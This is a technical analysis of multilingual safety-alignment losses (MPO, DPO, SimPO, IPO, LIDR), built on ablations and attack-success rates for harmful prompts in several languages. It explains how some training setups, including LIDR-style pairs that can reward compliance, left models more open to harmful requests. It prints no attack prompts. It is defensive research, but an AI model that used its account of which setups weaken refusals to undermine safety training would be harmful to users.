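In an appendix to the MPO paper, Zhao and colleagues write that when $\beta\, \mathrm{RG}^t$ exceeds the English gap, the model "is nudged to preserve or even enlarge its current gap". This is wrong for the loss as written, because a positive difference makes the update shrink the gap. Elsewhere in the paper, they correctly say that the loss penalizes deviations from the English gap and that the sign of the difference sets the direction of the update.

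A one-sided loss would come closer to the appendix:

$$\max\left(0,\; \mathrm{RG}^{\text{en}} - \beta\, \mathrm{RG}^t\right)^2$$

This term is zero for any gap above the target, so training would neither shrink nor enlarge such gaps. SLiC-HF, an older method, includes a one-sided term of this kind with a fixed threshold.

The distinction matters because some gaps exceed their targets before training begins. Qwen's average gap was 1.81 in Chinese and 1.87 in English. With English as the anchor and $\beta$ at 1.5, the Chinese gap should settle near 1.25, so the loss would push it down. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen toward English, its Chinese ASR did rise, from 10.2% to 13.7% on MultiJail and from 1.4% to 3.5% on AdvBench-X, while its ASR in Korean, Arabic and Bengali fell on both tests.

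This is weak evidence, because the rise is only about 11 prompts on each test and the explanation assumes that this run used the same $\beta$ as the main Qwen run, which was anchored to Chinese. But the formula predicts the rise, and the appendix's description would not.

### Comparison with DPO and SimPO

No finite reward gap minimizes DPO's loss on data like this. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to pairs in which one answer always wins. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a win probability of one requires an infinite difference in reward. The best DPO solution therefore gives the losing answer a probability of zero, however large the penalty for moving away from the reference model. This is the normal case in safety training, where the refusal wins every comparison in the data.

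A toy experiment with three possible answers and a data set that ranked them consistently confirmed the problem. Over 18,000 updates, DPO moved toward giving the top answer all the probability at every penalty strength. Developers commonly stop training early for this reason, and a run of 175 updates with a tiny learning rate is far from that limit. How far DPO moves a model therefore depends heavily on when the developer stops training.

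SimPO also keeps widening the gap after it reaches the fixed margin. The table compares the push on the Swahili gap in the worked example. Positive numbers widen the gap and negative ones narrow it. The SimPO column uses a $\beta$ of 2.0 and a margin of 1.0, both within the ranges that *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) recommends.

| Swahili gap | MPO, β = 1.0 | MPO, β = 1.5 | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
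| 0.05 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 1.05 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 1.58 | 0.0 | −2.4 | 0.2 |
| 2.00 | −0.8 | −4.3 | 0.1 |

The columns come from different losses, so values are best compared within each column. SimPO's gradient shrinks but never changes sign, while MPO's changes sign at the target reward gap.

Meng and colleagues found that raising SimPO's margin improved answer quality up to a point and then reduced it. SimPO doesn't penalize moving away from the original model, and Meng and colleagues attribute its stability partly to a small learning rate and varied training data. MPO's 100 harmful prompts are much less varied, which makes a finite target and a retention term more useful.

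### Comparison with IPO

The closest older relative of MPO's loss is identity preference optimization (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed as a remedy for DPO's missing stopping point. It is also a squared loss with a finite target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

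The constant $\tau$ sets how close the model stays to the reference model. In one example, there are two answers, one of which always wins, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. The best IPO solution gives the winner a probability of 62% when $\tau$ is 1 and 99% when $\tau$ is 0.1. DPO's best solution gives it 100% in both cases.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's target is the reference model's own log-ratio plus a constant. MPO instead takes its target from English, which is the main difference between the two methods when a model is weaker in some languages. If a per-token version of IPO used a constant of 1, an English gap of 1.58 would have a target of 2.58, and a Swahili gap of 0.05 would have a target of 1.05. Both languages would become safer by this measure, but the difference between them would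 still be 1.53. Under MPO, a language with a smaller initial gap has to increase it more.

Measuring from the reference model also has an advantage. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that IPO's squared loss keeps the trained model's log-ratios from moving too far from the reference model's. MPO loses this advantage in the target languages, because its loss doesn't measure how far the probability of a Swahili answer, for example, has moved from the reference model's, and its retention term covers only English prompts.

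IPO also uses the same target for every pair, no matter how clearly one answer is better. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that a uniform target pushes too hard on pairs whose answers are close in quality and too little on pairs with an obvious winner. MPO's targets vary with the English gap, so they could in principle avoid this, but only if the gap reflects how much better the refusal is. The gap also depends on the wording of the two answers, so it is a noisy measure for any single pair.

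### Matching the scores of a teacher

MPO also resembles a group of methods that train one model to reproduce the score differences of another. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) starts with a separate reward model, which scores two answers to the same prompt. It then trains the language model with a squared loss until the difference between its own implicit rewards matches the difference between those scores:

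$$\left((r_1 - r_2) - (R_1 - R_2)\right)^2$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the reward model's scores and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the implicit rewards. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) derives the same formula as a special case of a method that can compare more than two samples at once. Replacing $r_1 - r_2$ with the English gap and $R_1 - R_2$ with $\beta$ times the target-language gap gives MPO's loss.

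The teacher can also be another language model. In *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2024) first trained a small model on preferences and recorded how much this changed the log-probability of each answer. They then trained a larger model to change its own log-probabilities in proportion, again with a squared loss. This raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, from 39.7% to 49.6%. In some of their experiments the larger model surpassed its teacher, so a student trained to match a teacher is not necessarily limited to the teacher's level.

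In MPO the teacher and the student are the same model at different times and in different languages, so there is no need to train a separate reward model. But the comparison is less direct than in Zhu and colleagues' method, which compares two models on the same text. MPO compares an English text with its translation, which may have an odd refusal, a mistranslated prompt or three times as many tokens. The loss treats any difference these cause as a difference in safety.

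Another difference is that their target is the change that preference training made, while MPO's is the size of the English gap itself. MPO could not easily use that change as its target, because measuring it would require the models' unreleased earlier checkpoints.

### Two changes that made the model less safe than no training

Zhao and colleagues tested parts of the method by changing one at a time and retraining Llama. In one run, they replaced the retention term with a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here measures how much the trained model's predicted probabilities differ from the reference model's. In another, they kept the retention term but removed the division by length from the reward gap. The table gives ASR on MultiJail in percent.

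| Language | Untrained | MPO | KL penalty | No division by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6 | 2.2 | 14.6 | 17.8 |
| Chinese | 20.3 | 1.0 | 22.5 | 26.7 |
| Korean | 52.4 | 4.8 | 58.7 | 57.5 |
| Arabic | 16.8 | 1.9 | 22.5 | 26.7 |
| Bengali | 49.5 | 12.4 | 58.1 | 65.1 |
| Swahili | 37.8 | 10.8 | 75.9 | 77.1 |
| Average | 31.9 | 6.0 | 42.1 | 45.1 |

Both versions ended up less safe than the untrained model, with by far the largest decline in Swahili. Neither had become worse at following instructions overall. Their average MT-Bench scores were 5.32 and 5.41, slightly above the untrained model's 5.17, and their Swahili scores also rose a little.

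According to Zhao and colleagues, the KL penalty restrains the model so strongly that the gaps in other languages cannot move toward English. The unchanged English ASR fits this explanation. But if the penalty only restrained the model, the ASR should be between 31.9%, its value before training, and 4.9%, its value after training without any retention term. With the penalty it was 42.1%, so restraint alone can't explain the result.

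The translated pairs may also do some harm of their own, particularly in Swahili, and the penalty may have blocked more of the benefit than of the harm. Seven of the nine other training methods that Zhao and colleagues tried on Llama with the same 100 prompts also raised its Swahili ASR, though two of those increases were under two points. Machine-translated refusals could cause such harm by making the model less likely to use its own, more natural ones. The experiment does not test this explanation directly. It also covers only one version of the penalty, and a weaker one might have worked better.

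The result without length division is easier to explain. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to the length of unsafe answers, which can bias the gap enough to reverse the direction of training, because the loss shrinks gaps that exceed the target. In the invented example, the summed gap is 314 in English and 436 in Swahili, so with $\beta$ at 1.0 the difference inside the square is +122. Training then narrows the Swahili gap, which makes the refusal less probable relative to the unsafe answer.

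Zhao and colleagues do not report these summed gaps for the real pairs. The nearest available figures are Llama's DPO-style gaps, which are also sums but subtract the base model's log-probabilities. The gap was 27.0 in English, higher in Bengali (32.2), Swahili (29.8) and Arabic (27.9), and lower in Chinese (25.1) and Korean (22.8). Removing the division by length raised ASR most in the three languages with larger gaps than English, by 16 points in Bengali, 39 in Swahili and 10 in Arabic. ASR also rose by five or six points in Chinese and Korean, where this measure predicts no harm. Training in one language could have affected the others, since they share parameters.

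An indirect measure across only five languages can't establish the cause. But according to the appendix, training preserved or enlarged gaps that were above the target. If so, the inflated Swahili and Bengali gaps should have done little damage.

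## Whether the gain comes from English or from the size of the target

Reward-gap matching gives every translated pair a finite target taken from English. The loss would work the same way if a developer set the target to 1.58 by hand, so MPO's success doesn't by itself show that English matters, because the gain might come only from the size of the target.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the English gap is a better training signal than the alternatives. Their case has three premises:

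- English has the most reliable safety margin, because developers did most of their safety training in it.
- The English gap on each pair carries information that an average over all pairs lacks.
- The English gap is cleaner than the labels on machine-translated pairs, so it makes training less sensitive to translation errors.

They ran experiments that bear on each premise, mostly on Llama-3.1-8B. The results support the case less well than they claim.

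### Constant targets

If it matters that each pair has its own target, giving every pair the same one should work less well. Zhao and colleagues tried constant targets from 0.1 to 20. The table gives Llama's ASR on MultiJail, in percent, and its average MT-Bench score, which measures how well it follows instructions.

| Target | Average ASR | Arabic ASR | Swahili ASR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
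| Untrained | 31.9 | 16.8 | 37.8 | 5.17 |
| 0.1 | 56.9 | 63.4 | 85.1 | 4.82 |
| 0.5 | 21.2 | 14.3 | 45.1 | 5.09 |
| 1.0 | 7.2 | 1.9 | 18.4 | 4.99 |
| 1.58 | 5.1 | 0.3 | 14.0 | 5.17 |
| 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 4.47 |
| 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 9.2 | 4.69 |
| 10.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 4.16 |
| 20.0 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 4.65 |
| English gap (MPO) | 6.0 | 1.9 | 10.8 | 5.25 |

In Zhao and colleagues' own table, the constant 1.58, the average English gap, gives a slightly lower ASR than MPO does, although they write that it brings only limited improvements and conclude that targets for individual pairs are superior. The difference is smaller than the table suggests, because MPO's figures for the six languages average 5.5%, not the 6.0% reported. Out of 1,890 answers, MPO had 104 failures and the constant had 97. MPO did better in English, Chinese, Korean and Swahili, and the constant did better in Arabic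 and Bengali.

MPO has a small lead in usefulness, 5.25 against 5.17. The nine other training methods that Zhao and colleagues tried on Llama scored between 5.10 and 5.43 on the same test, so a lead of 0.08 is weak evidence.

The gradient shows why the two versions might behave so similarly. Write $c_i$ for the English gap on pair $i$, $\bar{c}$ for the average English gap, and $d_i = c_i - \bar{c}$ for the difference. Summed over the pairs in one target language, MPO's gradient is

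$$\sum_i 2\beta\left(\beta\,\mathrm{RG}_i^t - c_i\right)\nabla_\theta \mathrm{RG}_i^t = \sum_i 2\beta\left(\beta\,\mathrm{RG}_i^t - \bar{c}\right)\nabla_\theta \mathrm{RG}_i^t - 2\beta\sum_i d_i\,\nabla_\theta \mathrm{RG}_i^t$$

The first sum on the right is the gradient for a constant target of $\bar{c}$. The last sum contains everything the individual English values add. The differences $d_i$ add up to zero, so if every pair moved the parameters in the same direction by the same amount, the last sum would be zero and the constant target would do exactly as well. Refusals to different prompts use similar wording, so their gradients probably overlap a good deal.

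A cleaner test would shuffle the English gaps among the pairs, which would keep the average and spread of the targets but break the link between each target and its prompt. If training on the shuffled gaps worked as well as MPO, the gain would not depend on that link. Zhao and colleagues do not report such a test.

### How large the target should be

The size of the constant target made a large difference. A target of 0.1 left Llama much less safe than no training did. This is partly because the loss narrows any gap above its target, and Llama's average Arabic gap was already 0.60. Arabic ASR rose by 47 points. But Swahili ASR rose just as much, even though the average Swahili gap started at 0.05, below the target. Swahili ASR also rose with a target of 0.5 and fell only with targets of 1.0 or more. This fits the earlier suspicion that training on the translated Swahili pairs does some harm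 of its own, which a large target may outweigh.

In the table, safety stops improving when the constant reaches about 2.0, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as improving steadily as the constant grows. Usefulness drops sharply as the constant rises from 1.58 to 2.0, mostly outside English. The MT-Bench score falls from 5.02 to 3.43 in Arabic and from 5.16 to 4.01 in Japanese, but only from 7.26 to 7.04 in English. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to large changes in the model's parameters, which the retention term did not prevent.

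The average English gap is therefore a useful constant, even if using each pair's own gap adds little. Of the eight constants, it happened to give the best usefulness, with an ASR close to the lowest. A developer could find a similar number by trying several constants, but each attempt requires another training run. MPO doesn't avoid this search entirely, because tuning $\beta$ also changes the size of the target.

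The size of the target may also explain part of MPO's advantage over SimPO, which multiplies the same per-token gap by $\beta$ and compares the result with a fixed margin. Zhao and colleagues tried $\beta$ values of 2.0 and 2.5 and margins from 1.0 to 1.6, so a pair cleared the margin once its gap reached between 0.4 and 0.8, depending on the settings. SimPO's average ASR on MultiJail was 23.0%, close to the 21.2% for a constant of 0.5. To raise the required gap to 1.58 with $\beta$ at 2.0, SimPO would need a margin of about 3.2, which is outside the range they searched. The two methods differ in other ways, including the retention term, so the similar results could be a coincidence.

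### Arabic, Swahili and Bengali as anchors

Zhao and colleagues also took Llama's targets from languages other than English. They conclude that none of these anchors meaningfully improved safety, and that English is therefore the more reliable signal. But changing the anchor language also changes the size of the target. The table compares each anchor with the closest constant.

| Anchor | Average gap | ASR with this anchor | Closest constant | ASR with the constant |
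|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 6.0 | 1.58 | 5.1 |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 17.0 | 0.5 | 21.2 |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 44.5 | 0.1 | 56.9 |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 58.2 | 0.1 | 56.9 |

The size of the target accounts for most of this pattern. Linear interpolation between the results for constants of 0.5 and 1.0 gives an ASR of about 18% for a target of 0.60, and the Arabic anchor gave 17.0%. That is also roughly half the untrained model's 31.9%, so it seems to be a meaningful improvement. The Arabic anchor and the constant of 0.5 gave results within seven percentage points of each other in every language except Arabic, where ASR was 4.1% with the anchor and 14.3% with the constant.

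Average target size doesn't explain everything. The Swahili and Bengali gaps differ by only 0.01, but the two anchors produced ASRs 14 points apart. The individual targets may be spread differently around the two averages. If the retention term followed the anchor, each run also used a different language in that term. Single training runs can also differ by chance, so repeated runs would be needed to tell whether the 14-point difference is more than noise.

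Anchoring to these three languages could not test whether English is special, because their gaps are all much smaller than English's. A test would need another anchor language with a gap about as large.

### A Chinese anchor for Qwen2.5

Qwen2.5-7B provides such a test. Its average gap is 1.87 in English and 1.81 in Chinese, so the two anchors set almost the same average target. If only the size of the target mattered, they should give similar results. Zhao and colleagues found that the Chinese anchor worked better and used it for their main Qwen results. The table gives ASR on MultiJail in percent.

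| Language | Untrained | English anchor | Chinese anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12.7 | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| Chinese | 10.2 | 13.7 | 6.7 |
| Korean | 15.9 | 13.3 | 8.9 |
| Arabic | 15.9 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| Bengali | 73.0 | 64.4 | 53.7 |
| Swahili | 98.1 | 98.7 | 92.4 |
| Average | 37.6 | 35.6 | 30.3 |

The Chinese anchor did better than the English one in all six languages. It also did better on AdvBench-X, where the average ASR was 18.2% with Chinese, 23.0% with English and 25.3% without training. On this model, MPO with the English anchor had a higher average ASR on MultiJail than four of the nine other training methods, including plain supervised fine-tuning, which trains only on the refusals.

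Chinese may be Qwen's more reliable language for safety. Before training, Qwen failed on fewer prompts in Chinese than in English, both on MultiJail and on the 100 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. That would support anchoring to a model's safest language. The anchor text also may not need to be especially clean, since the Chinese pairs, unlike the English ones, came from Google Translate.

If English was among the trained languages in the run anchored to Chinese, the loss should have narrowed the English gap from 1.87 to about 1.2, with $\beta$ at 1.5. On any account based on gap size, English ASR should then have risen, but it fell from 12.7% to 7.3%. This weakens the case that a narrower gap caused the rise in Chinese ASR under the English anchor.

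### English as a source in other methods

A related method gave the opposite ranking on a newer Qwen model. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of one model, a student and a teacher. The student receives a harmful prompt in Bengali, for example. The teacher receives the same prompt along with its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Training moves the student's predictions toward the teacher's. On Qwen3-8B, switching the teacher from English to Chinese raised the average ASR on MultiJail from 9.9% to 10.7% with teacher-written training text, and from 10.0% to 11.8% with student-written text. These differences are small, and ASR with either language was far below the 21.7% measured without training.

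English has a larger advantage in some work on reasoning. *Soft Token Alignment for Cross-Lingual Reasoning* (2026) aligns a model's reasoning in other languages with its reasoning in a pivot language. Accuracy on Swahili math problems was 53.5% with English as the pivot, 40.6% with Chinese and 36.8% with French. The paper attributes the differences to how well the model represents each pivot language after pretraining. But solving a math problem takes more skill in a language than refusing a request does, so the result may not apply to safety.

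In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested English as a source of safety training. They took a version of Llama-3.1-8B from which other developers had removed the tendency to refuse, ran DPO on pairs in one language at a time, and tested each resulting model in 12 European languages. The attack success rate averaged 2.5% after training in English, 3.5% after French, 15.1% after Lithuanian and 20.8% after Latvian. A model had written the pairs separately in each language, so translation errors can't explain the ranking.

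English was the best single training language for the small model, but French came close. After training on English alone, the 70B version still had an ASR of 19.8% in Slovenian, compared with 1.5% after training on all 12 languages. These experiments used English as training data, whereas MPO uses it to set targets for data in other languages, and a language could be good for one purpose and only average for the other.

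A language can also be reliable on average but unreliable on particular examples. *CM-Align* (2025) builds preference data for other languages around English reference answers. On math problems, where the correct answer is known, it finds that more accurate English references led to more accurate preference data in the other languages. It therefore uses only the English references that look most reliable. MPO has no comparable filter, so an English gap that is low only because the refusal is oddly worded still becomes the target for all six translations.

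### Why the target must stay fixed

Zhao and colleagues searched the same ranges of learning rates, training lengths and $\beta$ values for the version of MPO that computes its targets with the model in training, and kept the best result for each model. ASR on MultiJail rose from 6.0% with fixed targets to 64.7% for Llama, from 6.8% to 8.0% for Gemma and from 30.3% to 35.1% for Qwen. MT-Bench scores fell slightly for all three.

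With a moving target, the English gap is no longer a constant, so the gradient for one pair gains a second term:

$$2\left(\beta\,\mathrm{RG}^t - \mathrm{RG}^{\text{en}}\right)\left(\beta\,\nabla_\theta \mathrm{RG}^t - \nabla_\theta \mathrm{RG}^{\text{en}}\right)$$

Llama's average gaps are 0.05 in Swahili and 1.58 in English. With $\beta$ at 1.0, an update still widens the Swahili gap, but it now also narrows the English gap. The loss is zero whenever the two gaps are equal, even if both are zero and the model has no preference for refusing in either language. Zhao and colleagues call this a collapse toward a trivial solution, and add that training can become unstable because both sides of the comparison change at once.

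However, the loss does not favor zero over any other shared value. If each language's gap could move independently, then with $\beta$ at 1.0, every increase in a target language's gap would come with an equal decrease in the English gap. The total would stay the same, and all the gaps would meet at their average. Llama's average is 0.49 for the six languages with published figures.

A constant target of 0.5 gave an ASR of 21.2%, so the gaps meeting at 0.49 would not explain an ASR of 64.7%. Llama's English ASR rose from 14.6% to 56.5%. Either the gaps fell much further than this simple model predicts, or instability caused most of the increase in ASR. The final gaps would show which, but Zhao and colleagues do not report them. Collapse is not inevitable, since Gemma and Qwen both ended up somewhat safer than before training.

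Qin and colleagues had a similar problem when they let their teacher change during training. With a frozen teacher, Qwen3-8B's average ASR on MultiJail was 10.0%. Mixing a little of the student into the teacher at each step raised it to 12.0% with a 1% share, 14.7% with 2% and 35.5% with 5%, which is well above the untrained model's ASR. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the 1% and 2% shares lowered ASR by about a point, so slow changes to the teacher are not always harmful.

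These experiments are good evidence for a fixed target. They don't favor English over a constant, which is fixed too.

### Translation errors and the amount of data

MPO's loss uses a translated preference pair for every target-language gap, and English supplies only the number that the gap has to reach. Lemofouet and colleagues therefore misread MPO when they describe it as avoiding the need for preference pairs in each target language.

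To test how much translation quality matters, Zhao and colleagues made three versions of Llama's training set, each with a different size of NLLB, a family of open translation models. The models had 600 million, 1.3 billion and 3.3 billion parameters, and larger ones generally translate more accurately. MPO had the lowest ASR with all three versions. Its ASR also changed little between them, much less than that of DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO.

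This is evidence that MPO tolerates noise, but it doesn't show that the English target is the reason. Any finite target, including a constant, would limit how far training can go on a bad pair. A finite target probably isn't enough for stability, because IPO has one and was among the less stable methods. But IPO also doesn't divide by length, which could explain its instability instead. Training with the constant target of 1.58 on the three NLLB versions would show whether English contributes anything to MPO's stability.

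An English target could sometimes make a translation error worse, because the English gap doesn't measure translation quality. Suppose Llama rejects a request very firmly in English, with a gap of 3.0, but the Swahili translation has turned the request into a harmless question. If the Swahili gap is 0.05, the push toward refusing that question is proportional to 2.95. With a constant target of 1.58, it would be proportional to 1.53.

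Better text in the target language seems to help MPO. Zhao and colleagues also used pairs made with MAPO, an earlier method in which the model writes several answers in the target language and a translation model ranks them by how closely they match the English answer. With these pairs, MPO's ASR on MultiJail fell from 12.4% to 9.5% in Bengali and from 10.8% to 8.3% in Swahili. DPO's average ASR, by contrast, was higher with MAPO's pairs (16.4%) than with the Google translations (14.7%).

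Zhao and colleagues also varied the amount of data from 100 to 400 pairs per language. MPO stayed stable and was the safest method throughout, but it gained little from extra data. Several other methods became less safe as the data grew. They conclude that a better training signal matters far more than more data.

Another possible explanation is the number of updates. With the same batch size and two passes through the data, 400 pairs per language would mean about 700 updates instead of 175. DPO and SimPO would keep widening the gaps throughout, while MPO would not. Training every method for the same number of updates would separate the effect of more data from that of longer training.

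## Using the model's own English answers and judgments as the reward

MPO needs text from outside the model. MPO's unsafe answers came from PKU-SafeRLHF, and its translations came from Google. *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-Improving* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method, LIDR, that needs only prompts. The model writes every answer, translates the answers itself, and treats whichever answer was originally written in English as the better one.

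MPO therefore takes the size of the reward gap from English, while LIDR takes only a ranking that places the answer of English origin above the other one, without specifying by how much.

### How LIDR builds its pairs

The method starts with a model that can follow instructions and a set of prompts in several languages. Yang and colleagues sampled 1,000 everyday instructions from Alpagasus, an English collection, and put them into Spanish, French, German and Russian with Google Translate. Each round of training then has four steps:

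1. The model answers every prompt in every language.
2. It translates each English answer into the other languages. For each prompt, it also translates one randomly chosen non-English answer into English.
3. A program assembles the pairs. For a Spanish prompt, the preferred answer is the English answer translated into Spanish, and the dispreferred one is the answer the model wrote directly in Spanish. For an English prompt, the preferred answer is the original English one, and the dispreferred one is the answer translated into English.
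4. The model trains on all the pairs.

Writing $y^{\text{en}\to t}$ for an English answer translated into language $t$, the two rankings are

$$y^{\text{en}\to t} \succ y^{t} \qquad \text{and} \qquad y^{\text{en}} \succ y^{t\to\text{en}}$$

The loss is DPO's plus a likelihood term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}\right]$$

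The DPO loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers, so it can fall even if both become less probable. The likelihood term counters this by raising the preferred answer's average log-probability per token. Yang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and trained on the data once per round.

The trained model then becomes the starting point and reference model for the next round, and it writes a new set of answers. The standard is fixed within a round but changes between rounds, whereas MPO's targets never change.

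### Whether translation preserves the ranking

LIDR assumes that the model's English answers are better than its answers in other languages and that they stay better after translation. Yang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 100 prompts. GPT-4 scored the answers from 0 to 10 and compared the two answers in each of 100 pairs per language. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which GPT-4 preferred the answer that LIDR labels as better.

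| Language | Score, written directly | Score, translated from English | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 8.34 | 9.32 | 0.57 |
| French | 6.43 | 9.17 | 0.60 |
| Italian | 6.66 | 8.72 | 0.57 |
| German | 4.69 | 8.96 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 2.21 | 7.75 | 0.74 |
| Japanese | 0.76 | 7.89 | 0.79 |

In English, the original answers scored 9.60 and the answers translated from other languages scored 8.03, with a pair accuracy of 0.72.

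Every difference is in the direction LIDR assumes, but some are weak. With 100 pairs, chance alone could plausibly produce an accuracy of 0.57. Spanish, French and Italian together have 174 correct pairs out of 300, which is harder to attribute to chance, but GPT-4 still did not agree with about four in ten of the labels.

The high accuracies may also reflect whether the model answered in the right language, which is a narrower measure than quality. Llama often answered Japanese and Russian prompts in the wrong language, and GPT-4's instructions required an answer in the language of the prompt. The score of 0.76 in Japanese mostly reflects this failure. In those languages, many of LIDR's pairs teach the model to answer in the right language, which is useful but provides little evidence of whether the ranking preserves finer differences. After one round of training, pair accuracy in German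 and Russian fell to around the level of Spanish and French, leaving less to learn from the ranking.

The labels favor the translated answer in every Spanish pair, including the 43 in 100 where GPT-4 did not prefer it. The model can therefore lower its loss on these pairs by favoring any sign of translation, including awkward phrasing. In the English pairs, the labels always favor the untranslated answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the signal is coarse and that translation artifacts limit the quality of the answers.

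### Results on following instructions

Yang and colleagues tested models on X-AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts in several languages. GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, a strong model at the time, and the win rate is how often GPT-4 picks the tested model's answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average win rate over the five training languages rose from 14.7% to 20.9% after one round and 22.2% after two. Its largest gain was in Russian, from 7.8% to 19.3%. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which seldom answers in the wrong language, improved from 16.0% to 21.9%.

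Llama's English results also improved, from 24.9% to 34.1%. The preferred English answers are the model's own, so it had no better answers to copy. Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to the dispreferred answers, from which the model learns what to avoid. The gain matters because each round's translations start from English answers.

Yang and colleagues also trained Llama only to reproduce its own translated English answers, with no dispreferred answers, which helps separate the effect of the ranking from that of the translated text. The average win rate over the four non-English languages rose from 12.2% to 17.4%, compared with 19.2% for LIDR, so copying translated answers gives about three-quarters of LIDR's gain outside English. The ranking made its largest difference in English, where the copying run's win rate fell to 21.9%.

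LIDR helped much less in languages that the model writes badly. In a separate experiment on Bengali, Swahili and Thai, with GPT-4o as the judge, Llama's win rate rose from 2.8% to 28.1% in Thai, but only from 1.1% to 4.5% in Bengali and from 1.0% to 2.1% in Swahili. Replacing the model's translations with Google's raised the final win rates slightly, to 6.0% in Bengali and 3.5% in Swahili. Yang and colleagues attribute the small gains to gaps in the pretraining data, which this kind of training can't make up for.

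For math, they kept only the problems that the model had solved correctly in English, so that the preferred answer started from a correct solution. LIDR has no such check for ordinary instructions. Two rounds raised Llama's average math accuracy in the five training languages from 51.5% to 63.2%.

### Why this ranking need not separate safe from unsafe answers

A similar check would be needed for harmful prompts. LIDR labels answers by where they began, and an answer that began in English isn't always a refusal. There are four possible combinations:

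| English answer | Target-language answer | What the pair teaches in the target language |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Unsafe | To refuse |
| Refusal | Refusal | To prefer a translated refusal to the model's own |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | To prefer one harmful answer to another |
| Unsafe | Refusal | To comply |

Only the case in the top row has the effect a developer wants. Training on the case in the second row could make the model less likely to give its own refusals, which are probably more natural. In the bottom two rows, the likelihood term directly raises the probability of a harmful answer.

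The balance between the top and bottom rows depends only on the two attack success rates. Let $a$ be the share of prompts in the top row, $b$ the share in the bottom row, and $c$ the share on which the model fails in both languages. The ASR is $a + c$ in the target language and $b + c$ in English, so

$$a - b = \text{ASR}^t - \text{ASR}^{\text{en}}$$

For untrained Llama-3.1 on MultiJail, this difference is 37.8 percentage points in Korean and 23.2 in Swahili, but only 2.2 in Arabic. If failures in English and Arabic were unrelated, about 14% of the Arabic pairs would teach refusal and 12% would teach compliance. The failures probably overlap, which would shrink both shares but leave the difference at 2.2 points. For Qwen2.5 in Chinese the difference is −2.5 points, so slightly more pairs would teach compliance than refusal. (These rates count irrelevant answers as failures, so some of the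 "unsafe" answers would be nonsense.)

The tests of LIDR's premise don't address this problem. Under GPT-4's instructions, answers had to be in the right language, fluent, helpful, detailed and accurate, and do what the prompt requested. None of these criteria covered safety, and a detailed answer to a harmful request would meet most of them better than a refusal. Yang and colleagues did not measure refusal in any of their experiments.

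A developer could adapt the filter from the math experiment and keep only prompts that the model refuses in English. This would remove the bottom two rows of the table. It would also require a way to recognize refusals, so the ranking by language would no longer be enough.

### The safety tests on LIDR and MAPO data

Zhao and colleagues tested the safety of models trained on data made with LIDR and with MAPO, the earlier method that ranks a model's answers in the target language by how closely they match its English answer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each kind of data twice, once with the method's usual loss (DPO with the likelihood term for LIDR, plain DPO for MAPO) and once with MPO's loss. The table gives ASR on MultiJail in percent.

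| Language | Untrained | LIDR data, normal loss | LIDR data, MPO loss | MAPO data, normal loss | MAPO data, MPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Chinese | 20.3 | 6.0 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Korean | 52.4 | 18.1 | 1.9 | 15.9 | 3.2 |
| Arabic | 16.8 | 19.4 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Bengali | 49.5 | 80.0 | 8.9 | 27.7 | 9.5 |
| Swahili | 37.8 | 81.3 | 11.1 | 42.9 | 8.3 |
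| Average | 31.9 | 34.5 | 5.6 | 16.4 | 4.7 |

Training on the LIDR data with its normal loss left the model slightly less safe on average than it was before. ASR fell by more than half in English, Chinese and Korean, and in English it was slightly lower than with MPO's loss. But it rose by 30 points in Bengali and 43 in Swahili.

#### What the LIDR pairs contained

This may not have tested LIDR as its inventors designed it. Zhao and colleagues say that LIDR uses the model's own translation ability to convert English preference data into other languages. In the method that Yang and colleagues published, the model writes both answers and the label comes from the language each began in, so there is no English preference data to convert.

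The difference matters a lot for safety. If Zhao and colleagues had Llama translate ready-made English pairs, each pair still ranked a refusal above an unsafe answer, and only the translator had changed. If they followed the original procedure, the pairs would have included all four combinations above.

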